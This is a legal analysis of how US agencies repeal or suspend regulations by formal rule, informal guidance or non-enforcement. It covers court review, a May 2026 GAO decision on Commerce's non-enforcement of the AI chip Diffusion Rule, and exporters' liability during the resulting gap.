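The agency would probably lose in court, but a few more pages might have saved the repeal, because judges review the explanation much more strictly than the policy choice. The agency could have criticised the pilot, explained why partial audits would cost nearly as much as full ones, and given employers six months to prepare.

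### Claims that the old rule was illegal

An agency can try to avoid the questions about evidence and alternatives by arguing that the old rule was unlawful, so it had no choice but to repeal it. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had previously read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, which makes the argument riskier. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and a repeal with no other justification fails if they conclude that the old rule was lawful. If they agree that it was illegal, the repeal is more secure than before, because a later administration cannot bring the rule back by adopting another reading.

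A court can reverse a repeal that rests only on mistaken legal arguments, as the D.C. Circuit did to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in September 2025. Since the 1990s, EPA's rules had given plants a complete defence against liability if an emergency, such as an unforeseeable equipment failure, pushed their emissions over a limit. EPA repealed the defence in 2023 solely because it considered it unlawful under the Clean Air Act. Writing for the court in *SSM Litigation Group v. EPA*, Judge Rao (2025) rejected both of EPA's legal arguments. EPA had offered "no independent policy rationale" for the repeal, so the court reversed it.

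*Loper Bright* did not itself make any existing rule unlawful. Earlier decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding precedent. Hart-Curran and Kranz add that the case governs how courts read statutes and sets no requirements for agencies that change their own reading.

Even if a rule is illegal, that may not settle what should replace it. If the statute in the invented example let the agency regulate employers but not software vendors, the agency could still move the audit duty to employers, and *Regents* suggests that it must consider doing so. In February 2026, however, the D.C. Circuit rejected a complaint in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that an agency had poorly explained its change of position. The court agreed with the agency's new reading of the law, which left the agency no discretion. The two cases are compatible if a poor explanation is excused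 only where the law leaves the agency exactly one option.

### The memorandum of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 President Trump tried to use a regulation's illegality as a reason to skip the comment period too. In *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he listed ten Supreme Court decisions, beginning with *Loper Bright*, and ordered agencies to repeal regulations that were unlawful under them, without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary if the law requires the repeal anyway. Agencies also had to write a one-page explanation for each suspect regulation they decided to keep.

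In October 2025, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews rules for the White House, argued in *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* that no comment can make an unlawful rule lawful, and that an agency has no authority to keep such a rule even while it takes comments. OIRA told agencies to repeal a rule without waiting for a court to rule against it if they were convinced that it was unlawful and had "a reasonably good chance of success" in court. It also promised to review these repeals within 14 days, instead of the usual 90.

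This test doesn't fit the argument for it, because comments are superfluous only if the rule is certainly unlawful. If the agency has only a reasonably good chance of winning, a commenter could still show that it has misread the statute. EPA misread the statute on its emergency defence even after taking comments. OIRA conceded that an agency wanting to rely on policy reasons as well would typically have to take comments. An agency that skips them therefore tends to end up with a repeal that rests on legal grounds alone, the kind that failed in *SSM*.

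The debate over this has been mostly abstract. A critic on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argued that "unnecessary" covers only routine rules of no consequence to industry or the public. Supporters reply that Congress cannot have wanted agencies to keep enforcing illegal rules just to follow procedure. That reply has some merit where a court has struck down the rule or one just like it, but courts already allowed agencies to skip comments in that situation.

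Few agencies have used the theory. OIRA complained in its own memorandum that agencies "do not appear to be fully maximizing their energy". As of August 2026, Hart-Curran and Kranz had found no agency that had claimed good cause on the strength of a new reading of its statute under *Loper Bright*. Agencies more often reached for other ways of avoiding comments:

- The Energy Department repealed its definition of "showerhead" in April 2025, within a week of a presidential order to do so, and gave that order as its only reason. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads on sale already met the repealed standard.
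- In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed rules against practices that have a discriminatory effect, even without discriminatory intent, among recipients of federal money. It relied on the APA's exemption for grants. The Education Department followed in 2026, and civil rights groups called its use of the exemption improper, Education Week (2026) reported.
- EPA postponed the deadlines in several pollution rules through interim final rules.

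Agencies do not seem to be skipping notice and comment more often than they used to. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of final rules from late January to July 2025 skipped it. GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010 were higher, though the two counts may not be comparable. Agencies now give different justifications for skipping notice and comment, and they use them for larger repeals.

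### What courts have said

As far as Hart-Curran and Kranz's survey shows, no court had ruled directly on the April 2025 theory by August 2026, but older and related decisions mostly go against it. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency needs notice and comment even to rescind a rule it issued defectively. In 2025 a federal court in Texas rejected the government's claim that it could adopt a new reading of a statute without taking comments.

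A presidential order has not been enough either. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a halt to wind energy permits that agencies had justified by citing the president's directive. The government has done no better with the other exemptions. The D.C. Circuit (2025) found that a rule on truck drivers' licences probably lacked good cause, although the agency had cited public safety. In 2026 a trial court in Washington struck down most of a rule that cut back immigration appeals, because the rule was neither merely procedural nor a foreign affairs function. The government has appealed.

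Judges appointed by presidents of both parties have objected when agencies skip comment periods, and so have opponents of regulation. In August 2026, Judge Oldham (2026) ruled in *Mississippi v. Department of Energy* for a group of Republican-led states and against Biden-era efficiency standards for stoves, which the department had issued without prior comment. He described how agencies had tried to exploit "the good-cause loophole". He was interpreting a special energy statute, but his view of the general good-cause exception would also apply to repeals.

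Agencies have also asked courts to strike down their own rules, which would remove the need to repeal them. EPA did this with its 2024 limit on fine soot, after first defending the limit in court. The D.C. Circuit refused and unanimously upheld the limit on 26 June 2026 (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

### What law applies when a repeal fails

When a court vacates a repeal, the earlier rule ordinarily takes effect again. The D.C. Circuit confirmed this in *Action on Smoking and Health v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1983), after it had vacated the removal of several protections for non-smokers on airliners. The same happens when a court vacates a replacement rule. In March 2026, a federal judge in California vacated four endangered species regulations, some from 2019, and reinstated the rules they had replaced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge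 Tosses Endangered Species Rules Limiting Critical Habitat* (2026).

The Code of Federal Regulations can remain out of date after a court reverses a repeal. DRG News' *EPA withdraws 2023 affirmative defense rule* (2026) reported that EPA formally withdrew its 2023 repeal of the emergency defence on 28 May 2026. The D.C. Circuit had reversed the repeal nearly nine months earlier. During this repeal gap, a plant manager who looked up the defence in the Code would presumably not have found it, even though the court had reversed its repeal.

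A court may instead send a repeal back to the agency for a better explanation without striking it down in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. The D.C. Circuit weighs the seriousness of the defect against the disruption vacatur would cause, a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, calls vacatur the "default" remedy, and applied it to an airline fee rule after the Transportation Department had failed to take comments on a key study. Whether a flawed repeal stays in force may therefore depend on where the challengers sue.

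An agency can also repair a missing comment period before the court rules. In July 2025 EPA extended several pollution deadlines for steel mills by interim final rule, citing good cause. Environmental groups sued, and in December EPA reissued the extensions as a final rule after taking comments. Judge Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, then held that the complaint about good cause was moot because the court could give "no meaningful relief", and upheld the new deadlines. An agency can use the same sequence to repeal a rule, and if it finishes before the court rules, no court may decide whether the first repeal was lawful.

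Suppose the repeal of the AI audit rule took effect in April 2027, a yearly audit would have been due in December 2027, and a court ruled in June 2028.

| Outcome in June 2028 | Audits from then on | The December 2027 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Court upholds the repeal | Not required | Not owed |
| Court vacates the repeal | Required again | Arguably owed all along |
| Court sends the repeal back but leaves it in force | Not required for now | Not owed, unless a later ruling vacates the repeal |
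| Agency has already repeated the repeal after taking comments, and the court dismisses the case as moot | Not required | Not owed in practice, though no court has said whether the first repeal was valid |

Vacatur is the difficult case because courts often treat a vacated rule as void from the beginning, which would mean the repeal never happened. On that view, vendors who cancelled their audits in 2027 were breaching a rule that the Code no longer contained, and a gap opened retroactively in June 2028, covering the previous fourteen months. The section on liability discusses whether anyone could penalise those vendors.

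The agency cannot normally close that gap by repealing the rule again and backdating the repeal. *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned a Medicare payment rule that a lower court had struck down because the health department had skipped notice and comment. The department reissued the rule properly in 1984, applied it back to 1981, and demanded money from hospitals. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency can make retroactive rules only if Congress has expressly given it that power. A second repeal of the audit rule would therefore protect vendors only from the date it took effect. The agency could announce that it would not bring cases over the missed 2027 audit, but that would not bind anyone else with a right to sue.

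## When does an informal announcement count as a rule, and who can challenge it?

An agency can avoid a formal repeal by announcing that it now reads a rule differently, or that it will not apply the rule for the time being. Courts decide whether this is lawful based on what the announcement does and give little weight to its label, so a document headed "guidance" can turn out to be a legislative rule that needed a comment period. But someone with a right to sue has to bring the case, and Congress has removed most of that right for export controls.

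### How courts tell rules from guidance

Guidance, which needs no comment period, comes in two kinds. An interpretive rule explains what existing law requires. A general statement of policy describes how the agency plans to use its discretion, such as which violations its inspectors will look for first. A legislative rule, by contrast, changes what people must or may do.

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these disputes, admits the line between interpretive and legislative rules is "fuzzy". Under its test in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Wheeler* (2020), the agency must derive an interpretive rule from an existing text, such as a statute, regulation or court decision, whose meaning "compels or logically justifies" the agency's conclusion. A rule is legislative if it has a legal effect of its own, or if the agency meant to use the lawmaking power Congress delegated to it.

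The same court set out a more practical checklist in *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993). A rule is legislative if the agency would have no adequate basis for enforcement without it, if the agency explicitly invoked its lawmaking power, or if it amends an earlier legislative rule. The court also asked whether the agency had put the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, but it has since given that little weight. In repeal gaps, the deciding question is usually whether the announcement amends an earlier legislative rule.

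The invented rule from the previous section requires vendors of hiring tools to commission a yearly audit. Suppose the agency issues three memos without taking comments.

- It explains that a company which merely hosts somebody else's tool is not a "vendor". This is interpretive, provided the rule's own definition supports it.
- It tells inspectors to visit vendors with more than 1,000 customers first. This is a policy statement. Small vendors still owe the audit, and an inspector may still turn up.
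- It announces that no vendor need commission an audit until the agency has finished reviewing the rule. This is a legislative rule, because it removes a duty that the text plainly imposes.

An agency can withdraw guidance as easily as it issued it. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it withdrew that advice and took the opposite view, both times without asking for comments. The D.C. Circuit had held since 1997 that an agency needed a comment period to change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Court reasoned that because an agency needs no comment period to issue an interpretive rule, it needs none to amend or repeal one, even if the new reading is very different. People hurt by the change can still ask a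 court to review it under the APA, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *California Communities Against Toxics v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019).

*Perez* gives no such freedom to an agency that wants to drop a legislative rule by memo.

### A 90-day stay of the methane rule

In June 2016 EPA issued limits on leaks of methane and other pollutants from new oil and gas facilities. Operators had until 3 June 2017 to complete a first survey for leaks. Industry groups asked EPA to reconsider the rule, and in April 2017 its new administrator, Scott Pruitt, agreed. On 5 June EPA published a 90-day stay of parts of the rule and backdated it to 2 June, the day before the survey deadline. Less than two weeks later it proposed extending the stay for two years.

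In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), six environmental groups challenged EPA's stay of a rule, and the D.C. Circuit vacated the stay on 3 July. EPA and the industry had argued that no court could review the stay because EPA was still reconsidering the rule and might not change it. Two of the three judges agreed that a decision to reconsider a rule is not reviewable by itself. But the stay also excused operators from a survey deadline, and without the stay, those who missed the deadline would have faced fines and private lawsuits. The judges therefore considered the stay "tantamount to amending or revoking a rule". They compared it to forgiving a debt, which has legal consequences just as incurring one does.

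EPA also claimed an "inherent authority" to pause enforcement of a rule briefly while reconsidering it. The majority replied that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that a legislative rule binds the agency too until the agency properly amends or revokes it. The Clean Air Act does allow a stay of up to three months, but only if objectors raise something important that they could not practicably have raised during the comment period. The judges found that industry had been able to comment on all four issues EPA cited. One was an exemption that the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, had itself requested, though it later said it had no chance to discuss the details.

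Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented. She thought "hitting the pause button" was the opposite of a final decision. In her view, EPA was not ordering anyone to do anything and had only chosen to spend its resources on reconsidering the rule instead of enforcing it.

Her argument is probably the best defence of what BIS did with the chip rule in 2025, but it fits the methane stay better. EPA's stay had an end date and covered only the provisions under review, whereas BIS's policy had no end date and, as announced, covered the whole rule. Her view also lost. The full court refused to rehear the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt*.

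### Guidance that switched off the refrigerant rule

*Wheeler* is a closer match for the chip case. The Clean Air Act lets EPA decide which chemicals companies may use in place of substances that damage the ozone layer. EPA long approved hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for refrigeration and other uses. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2015 EPA prohibited some of them, including for companies already using them. In *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could stop companies from switching to HFCs but could not make companies that had already switched replace them. The court vacated the 2015 rule only "to the extent" that it required those companies to replace HFCs.

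The ban on new switches therefore survived. But in April 2018 EPA published a Federal Register notice, which it called guidance, announcing that it would not apply the HFC listings "for any purpose" until it had made a new rule. It did not take comments on the notice. EPA did have a practical problem, because the 2015 rule's tables of prohibited uses did not distinguish companies that had switched from those that had not, so it could not fix the rule by deleting words. EPA also worried about companies that used HFCs in one plant and ozone-depleting chemicals in another.

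The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and several states sued, and the court ruled 2–1 in their favor. EPA had acknowledged that *Mexichem* struck down only part of the rule, but it treated the whole rule as struck down, which freed companies still using ozone-depleting substances to switch to HFCs. Chief Judge Srinivasan wrote that this went beyond interpreting the earlier decision, and that only another legislative rule can amend a legislative rule.

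The notice was final even though EPA planned to write a permanent rule later. The judges pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration's "interim" limits on take-offs and landings at two New York airports had lasted more than ten years. If promising a later rule prevented review, an agency could put off review indefinitely.

The majority also listed alternatives that EPA could have tried, without promising that any would be lawful. EPA could have asked the *Mexichem* judges to reconsider how much of the rule to strike down, explained the unclear cases in an interpretive rule, settled hard cases one by one, or focused its enforcement on the companies that the rule still covered. It might also have issued an interim rule for good cause.

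Judge Rao dissented because she considered the notice interpretive. Under a 1994 regulation, every listing applied to every user of a chemical, so in her view EPA could not apply the 2015 tables to only some companies without rewriting them, and *Mexichem* effectively compelled EPA to drop them. According to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Vacates 2018 Rule on Use of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2020), she also warned in a footnote that the majority's suggestion of using enforcement discretion left "the offending rule on the books" and would produce "further uncertainty". The year after the chip press release brought the kind of uncertainty she described.

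BIS, like EPA, told the public that it would stop applying a whole rule until it wrote a new one. BIS could argue that it only told its officials not to enforce the rule, while EPA declared that the listings did not apply. But Commerce also wrote about the rule's requirements in the past tense, and it had less excuse than EPA, since no court had struck down any part of the chip rule. A court applying *Wheeler* would probably have found that the press release had to go through the procedure for a legislative rule. The export control statute changes that procedure, as explained below.

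### A memo the court would not review

EPA fared better when it used a memo to reverse an older memo. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed toxic pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined, is a "major source" and must meet the strictest standards. In 1995 an EPA official, John Seitz, wrote that a plant that was a major source on its first compliance date would remain one permanently, even if it later cut its emissions. EPA called this policy "once in, always in" and said it would put it into a regulation, but never did. In January 2018 William Wehrum, who ran EPA's air office, replaced the policy with a four-page memo concluding that the statute lets a plant leave the category whenever it accepts an enforceable limit below the thresholds.

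California and several environmental groups sued and lost, two to one, because the court found that the memo was not a final agency action. Courts normally review only final actions, which they identify with a two-part test from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have finished its decision-making, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The memo met the first condition, since it was plainly EPA's settled position, but not the second.

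The EPA memo in *California Communities* failed the second requirement, and Judge Wilkins called it "all bark and no bite". A plant that wanted to benefit from the memo had to ask a state regulator to change its permit, and its old limits applied until then. The regulator could ignore the memo without penalty. EPA conceded in court that neither it nor any plant could rely on the memo in a permit proceeding. Anyone who objected to the resulting permit could challenge it.

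Judge Rogers answered in dissent that the court had repeatedly reviewed guidance that bound EPA's own officials in permit decisions. In a 2000 case, the court had said that one such document "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree. The majority conceded that the question was "not free from doubt". But when the challengers asked the full court to rehear the case, no judge requested a vote, according to the D.C. Circuit's order in *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2020).

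The majority also distinguished whether an action is final from whether it is a legislative rule. Every legislative rule is a final action, but some final actions are guidance. A court can therefore review guidance that has direct legal consequences, even though the agency could issue it without seeking public comment.

Wehrum's memo differs from the methane stay and the refrigerant notice in two ways. The policy it reversed was itself only guidance, and plants could not act on the memo until somebody changed their permits. Oil companies, however, could skip their surveys at once, and an exporter that trusted the chip press release could likewise ship without asking anyone.

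### The GAO decision of May 2026

GAO is the only official body known to have ruled on the press release. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announced rescission was a rule under the CRA. If it was, Commerce should have sent it to Congress and GAO first. Commerce replied in January 2026, and GAO issued its decision, B-337935, on 12 May.

GAO began by separating the promised repeal from the order not to enforce. It had noticed that the press release existed in two versions. On the web page, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only started a rulemaking process and that the rule remained in the Code. GAO accepted this. Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so the planned rescission was not yet a final action and was not ripe for review under the CRA.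 (BIS has since returned to the other verb. In the November 2026 rule, BIS described itself as formalizing a rescission that it had "announced in May 2025".)

The order not to enforce, by contrast, easily met the CRA's definition of a rule. That definition, borrowed from the APA, is broad and includes guidance. It covers an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes how the agency works. Commerce had told everyone subject to the chip rule how its officials would act from then on, and had presented this as a change of policy.

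Commerce first argued that its order was not final, citing *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to review an opinion letter written by Federal Trade Commission staff. GAO replied that such cases concern when a private party may sue, which has no bearing on what Congress may oversee. It also cited its own decisions from May 2024. GAO had found that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was collecting comments and meant to revise it. It had also found that a Commerce notice inviting funding applications was final, because the notice settled how Commerce would judge them. Commerce identified no comment period, draft or other process that might change its order on the chip rule, so GAO treated the order as final.

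GAO was a little inconsistent. It dismissed the courts' finality test as irrelevant but excused the planned rescission for not being a final agency action. The result is still sensible, because announcing a plan to repeal a rule does not repeal it.

Commerce's second defence was that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The CRA exempts rules about an agency's own organization, procedure or practice if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce cited two GAO decisions that had applied this exemption to immigration policies. The first, in 2018, covered the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who entered the country illegally. The second, in 2023, covered the ending of a programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico to await their hearings. GAO found both cases different from Commerce's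 because immigration law still determined the migrants' rights as before, and the agencies had changed only how they used their discretion within it.

GAO found a better comparison in its January 2026 decision on the National Credit Union Administration, which had announced in a press statement that certain credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO held that dropping a reporting duty substantially affected outsiders, and it reasoned that suspending the chip rule's licensing duties did too. Commerce had also weakened its own argument by writing to GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

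The hardest decision for GAO to distinguish was one about student loans. In 2023 the Education Department gave borrowers a twelve-month "on-ramp" during which it would not report missed payments to credit bureaus or treat borrowers as in default. GAO had found the policy exempt because the debt remained due, interest accrued, and the penalties would return. But GAO wrote that the chip rule also remained "legally in effect", so on a strict view exporters' duties had changed no more than borrowers' had. GAO distinguished the two policies by their practical effect. The department had postponed penalties for a fixed time, while Commerce was behaving as though the rule no longer existed. This reasoning is persuasive for a policy that has no end date and applies to everybody, but it helps much less with intermediate cases, such as an agency that stops enforcing half a rule for three years.

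GAO also assumed that the policy covered the whole rule. Less than three weeks later, BIS stated in guidance that it had been enforcing the headquarters licence requirement all along, although GAO had listed the paragraph containing that requirement as suspended. GAO's conclusion probably still holds, because even by BIS's account the policy lifted the worldwide licence duty for every buyer without a parent in an embargoed country.

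GAO classifies some Commerce publications as rules but not others. In June 2026, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce* (2026) that a report on copper imports, which included recommendations to the president, was not a rule. StateScoop reported that GAO did rule against another Commerce agency for not first sending Congress a policy notice for a broadband funding programme.

### What Congress can do with it

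GAO cannot cancel a rule or order an agency to submit one. Its opinion mainly helps Congress vote on disapproving a rule through the CRA's fast procedure, which normally starts when the agency submits the rule. If the agency never does, the Senate has treated the printing of a GAO opinion in its official record as the starting point. That may be why Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. According to Pillsbury, GAO confirmed that BIS had not sent it the press release.

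Congress can use the procedure on a document that an agency did not treat as a rule. In 2025 it disapproved an Interior Department decision on how to manage the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, and the president signed the resolution. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, it had been unclear whether the decision was a rule until GAO decided the question. That decision came from the previous administration, but the chip policy was the president's own. Disapproving the chip policy would have required either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

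A successful vote would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy and barred BIS from adopting a similar one. But the CRA does not require an agency to prosecute anyone, so officials could have kept declining cases one at a time. Exporters would have lost the public assurance without knowing whether BIS would act.

BIS's formal repeal in November 2026 made the issue moot, because cancelling the press release now would not put the Diffusion Rule back in the Code. Disapproving the November rule could restore the Diffusion Rule, because the CRA treats a disapproved rule as though it had never taken effect. Disapproval would also undo the new controls on remote access.

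Companies and campaign groups cannot easily sue over a breach of the CRA, because Section 805 provides that no "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act is subject to judicial review. The D.C. Circuit held in *Montanans for Multiple Use v. Barbouletos* (2009) that this bars a claim that an agency never submitted its rule, and other appeals courts have agreed. A federal trial court in Idaho took the minority view in *Tugaw Ranches v. Interior* (2019), reasoning that Congress meant to shield only its own conduct. If that reading prevailed, an exporter accused of breaking an unsubmitted rule could cite the agency's failure to submit it as a defence.

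Without lawsuits, agencies face few consequences for ignoring the Congressional Review Act. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 and found that 119 had effective dates that did not comply with the Act's 60-day waiting period.

### Suing over a refusal to enforce

Outside the CRA, the usual obstacle to a challenge is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh how likely it is to win and whether its resources are better spent elsewhere, which judges are badly placed to do. It added that an agency that declines to act does not use its power to coerce anyone.

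Despite the presumption, a court can review a refusal if Congress gave the agency instructions on when it must enforce. The justices left open whether courts can also review a refusal when the agency acts only because it believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its statutory duties.

In *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), the D.C. Circuit distinguished a general enforcement policy from a single decision not to pursue somebody. A general policy is more likely to rest on a reading of the law, which judges can assess, and less likely to depend on the facts of one case. BIS's press release announced a general policy, and Commerce justified it by calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", which is an argument for repeal and has little to do with a shortage of inspectors. On this view,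 *Heckler* would not have shielded the policy from review. A claim that BIS had abdicated its duties would have been weaker, because it kept enforcing other controls on chips.

To have standing, a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. The companies an agency regulates are usually pleased when it lifts a rule, so the challenge has to come from people the rule protected. In *Wheeler*, the challengers argued that the notice would increase HFC use and so worsen climate change, which threatened New York state's coast and the seaside property of an NRDC member in New Jersey. The court accepted this, partly because nobody disputed that allowing more companies to use HFCs would increase emissions.

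It is hard to find a similar plaintiff for the chip rule, and nobody seems to have sued over the press release. The rule was mainly meant to protect national security, and courts usually don't accept an injury shared by the whole public as grounds to sue. An American data centre company might have claimed that it lost customers to a foreign rival that could buy chips only because BIS was not enforcing the rule. A company that had hoped to use one of the rule's new licence exceptions might also have had a case, since GAO counted them among what BIS had suspended. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests, though it suggested that the answer might differ if the government abandoned enforcement altogether.

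### The export control exemption

Even a plaintiff with a clear injury would have faced another barrier. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)) exempts functions exercised under it from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which include the APA's rules on notice and comment (section 553) and judicial review (sections 701 to 706). A challenger therefore cannot ask a court to set aside an export control as arbitrary, or because BIS took no comments. *Heckler* barely matters here because it interprets a provision that does not apply to these functions. *Pruitt* and *Wheeler* remain good evidence of what a suspension is, but the statutes that allowed the judges to vacate one do not apply to BIS.

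Courts can still hear narrow claims that BIS violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. A Chinese textile group made the second claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after BIS restricted exports to one of its companies over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 Act ruled out APA review, and that the company was unlikely to meet the very demanding test for showing that BIS had acted outside the statute. An opponent of the chip press release would have had at least as much trouble, because they would have had to identify a specific statutory command that BIS had defied. Companies still sue over export controls. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech went to court that month over controls that had forced Anthropic to remove public access to two of its AI models.

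The GAO decision does not mention section 4821, which contains the exemption, and none of the arguments it reported from Commerce relied on that section. GAO explained that Commerce would need to take "various steps" to rescind the chip rule, and a footnote referred readers to section 553, the notice-and-comment provision. GAO cited section 553 again when it observed that Commerce had identified no process that might alter the non-enforcement order. BIS did not have to take comments before repealing the rule, although a reader of the decision could easily conclude that it did. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the rule first and invited comments afterwards.

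GAO's main conclusion doesn't depend on this point, because the CRA is a separate part of title 5 (sections 801 to 808) that the exemption does not list. The exemption does list section 551, which defines "rule", so Commerce might have argued that the press release could not be one. But the CRA adopts that definition as its own and applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An export rule can therefore skip the comment period and still have to go to Congress.

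The exemption also does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to publish their general rules, statements of general policy, and any amendments or repeals in the Federal Register. An agency generally cannot use an unpublished document against someone who had no actual notice of it. BIS could therefore repeal the rule without taking comments, but it still had to publish the repeal, and arguably the non-enforcement policy as well. A press release met neither requirement, so the rule stayed in force after May 2025.

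Only months after the chip press release, BIS suspended another export rule by publishing a final rule in the Federal Register. The suspended rule, issued in September 2025, had extended restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended it in November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, and a year later extended the suspension the same way until 10 January 2027. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cited section 4821(a) as its reason for not taking comments first and listed each part of the regulations that the suspension affected. BIS could have used the same method to suspend the Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

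## What can a company be held liable for during a gap?

If BIS had published a rule suspending the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could have legally shipped without the new licence. Under a non-enforcement policy, a company that ignores the rule still commits a violation, but the government has chosen not to act on it for now. Officials can change their minds, and their successors are not bound by the policy.

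BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out ten general prohibitions, allows a company to make a restricted shipment only with a licence or under a licence exception, so a press release does not authorise the shipment.

A later repeal does not make the earlier shipments lawful either. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people for breaking a wartime price regulation that had since been revoked, because the statute behind it was still in force. BIS's November 2026 repeal therefore ended the worldwide licence requirement only from then on. BIS is unlikely to pursue earlier shipments now, but its future leaders could.

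The statute, as published on govinfo, allows a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*, and the higher figure applies to each violation. BIS can also bar a company from all trade in goods covered by the regulations, and other businesses may not take part in such trade with a banned company. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully.

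### How long the exposure lasts

The government has five years to bring an export control case, as Pillsbury reminded clients in May 2026. If a distributor shipped chips without a required licence in October 2025, BIS can bring a case until October 2030. The next administration takes office in January 2029, so it would have about 21 months to bring that case. It would have almost three years for a shipment made the day before the formal repeal.

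Congress can lengthen these limits before they expire. In April 2024 it doubled the limit for violations of the main US sanctions law from five years to ten, and the Treasury Department applied the longer limit to every violation for which the old one had not yet expired. BIS officials said in 2025 that they had considered a longer limit for some export violations too. BIS can also require a company to agree to suspend the limit in return for more time to finish a voluntary disclosure.

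### Goods that stay tainted

General Prohibition 10 extends the risk to people who had no part in the original sale. Among other things, it forbids anyone to sell, move, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. No licence exception applies.

If the distributor's October 2025 shipment went to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company without the required licence, a repair firm that knows this commits a new violation if it replaces a faulty part in 2028. BIS would have until 2033 to act on that violation. A bank that refinances the servers knowing about the missing licence also commits a violation. Not knowing is a defence, but the regulations count awareness of a "high probability" that the licence was missing as knowledge, and BIS has warned companies against deliberately avoiding the facts.

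Illegally exported goods can remain restricted after the rule their export violated has ended. The United States ended its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004, but it was still illegal to deal with equipment that companies had illegally shipped there earlier. BIS had to write a special section, reproduced in its *Part 764*, to let others work with that equipment. Even for less sensitive items, they had to report how the equipment had reached Libya, and the report was due within 90 days of first dealing with it. Companies that had taken part in the illegal shipments could not use the section at all.

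BIS's May 2026 guidance made a similar but looser concession to "bona fide" data centre operators. According to Baker McKenzie, this "seems to provide relief" from General Prohibition 10, but BIS can withdraw the relief at any time, and banks and repair firms that are not operators may not qualify.

### What lawyers told their clients

Advisers disagreed from the beginning about how far to trust the press release. In 2025 Baker McKenzie wrote that, for compliance purposes, the announcement "appears to restore" the regulations as they stood before the Diffusion Rule. The firm considered the control on AI model weights "effectively" gone. But it also told clients that Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world still needed a licence for top-band chips, which is what BIS confirmed a year later. (It cited section 744.23, from which the Diffusion Rule had removed those chips.)

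Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who runs a trade consultancy, was more cautious. At a BIS advisory committee meeting in June 2025, she said she would advise companies "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025). She did not want a client's defence to rest on a website notice that contradicted the Federal Register. She also said that senior officials were promising more enforcement and higher penalties.

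Laird's advice was the safest legally but the hardest to follow commercially, because a company that took it would have applied for licences under a rule BIS no longer supported while its competitors shipped without them.

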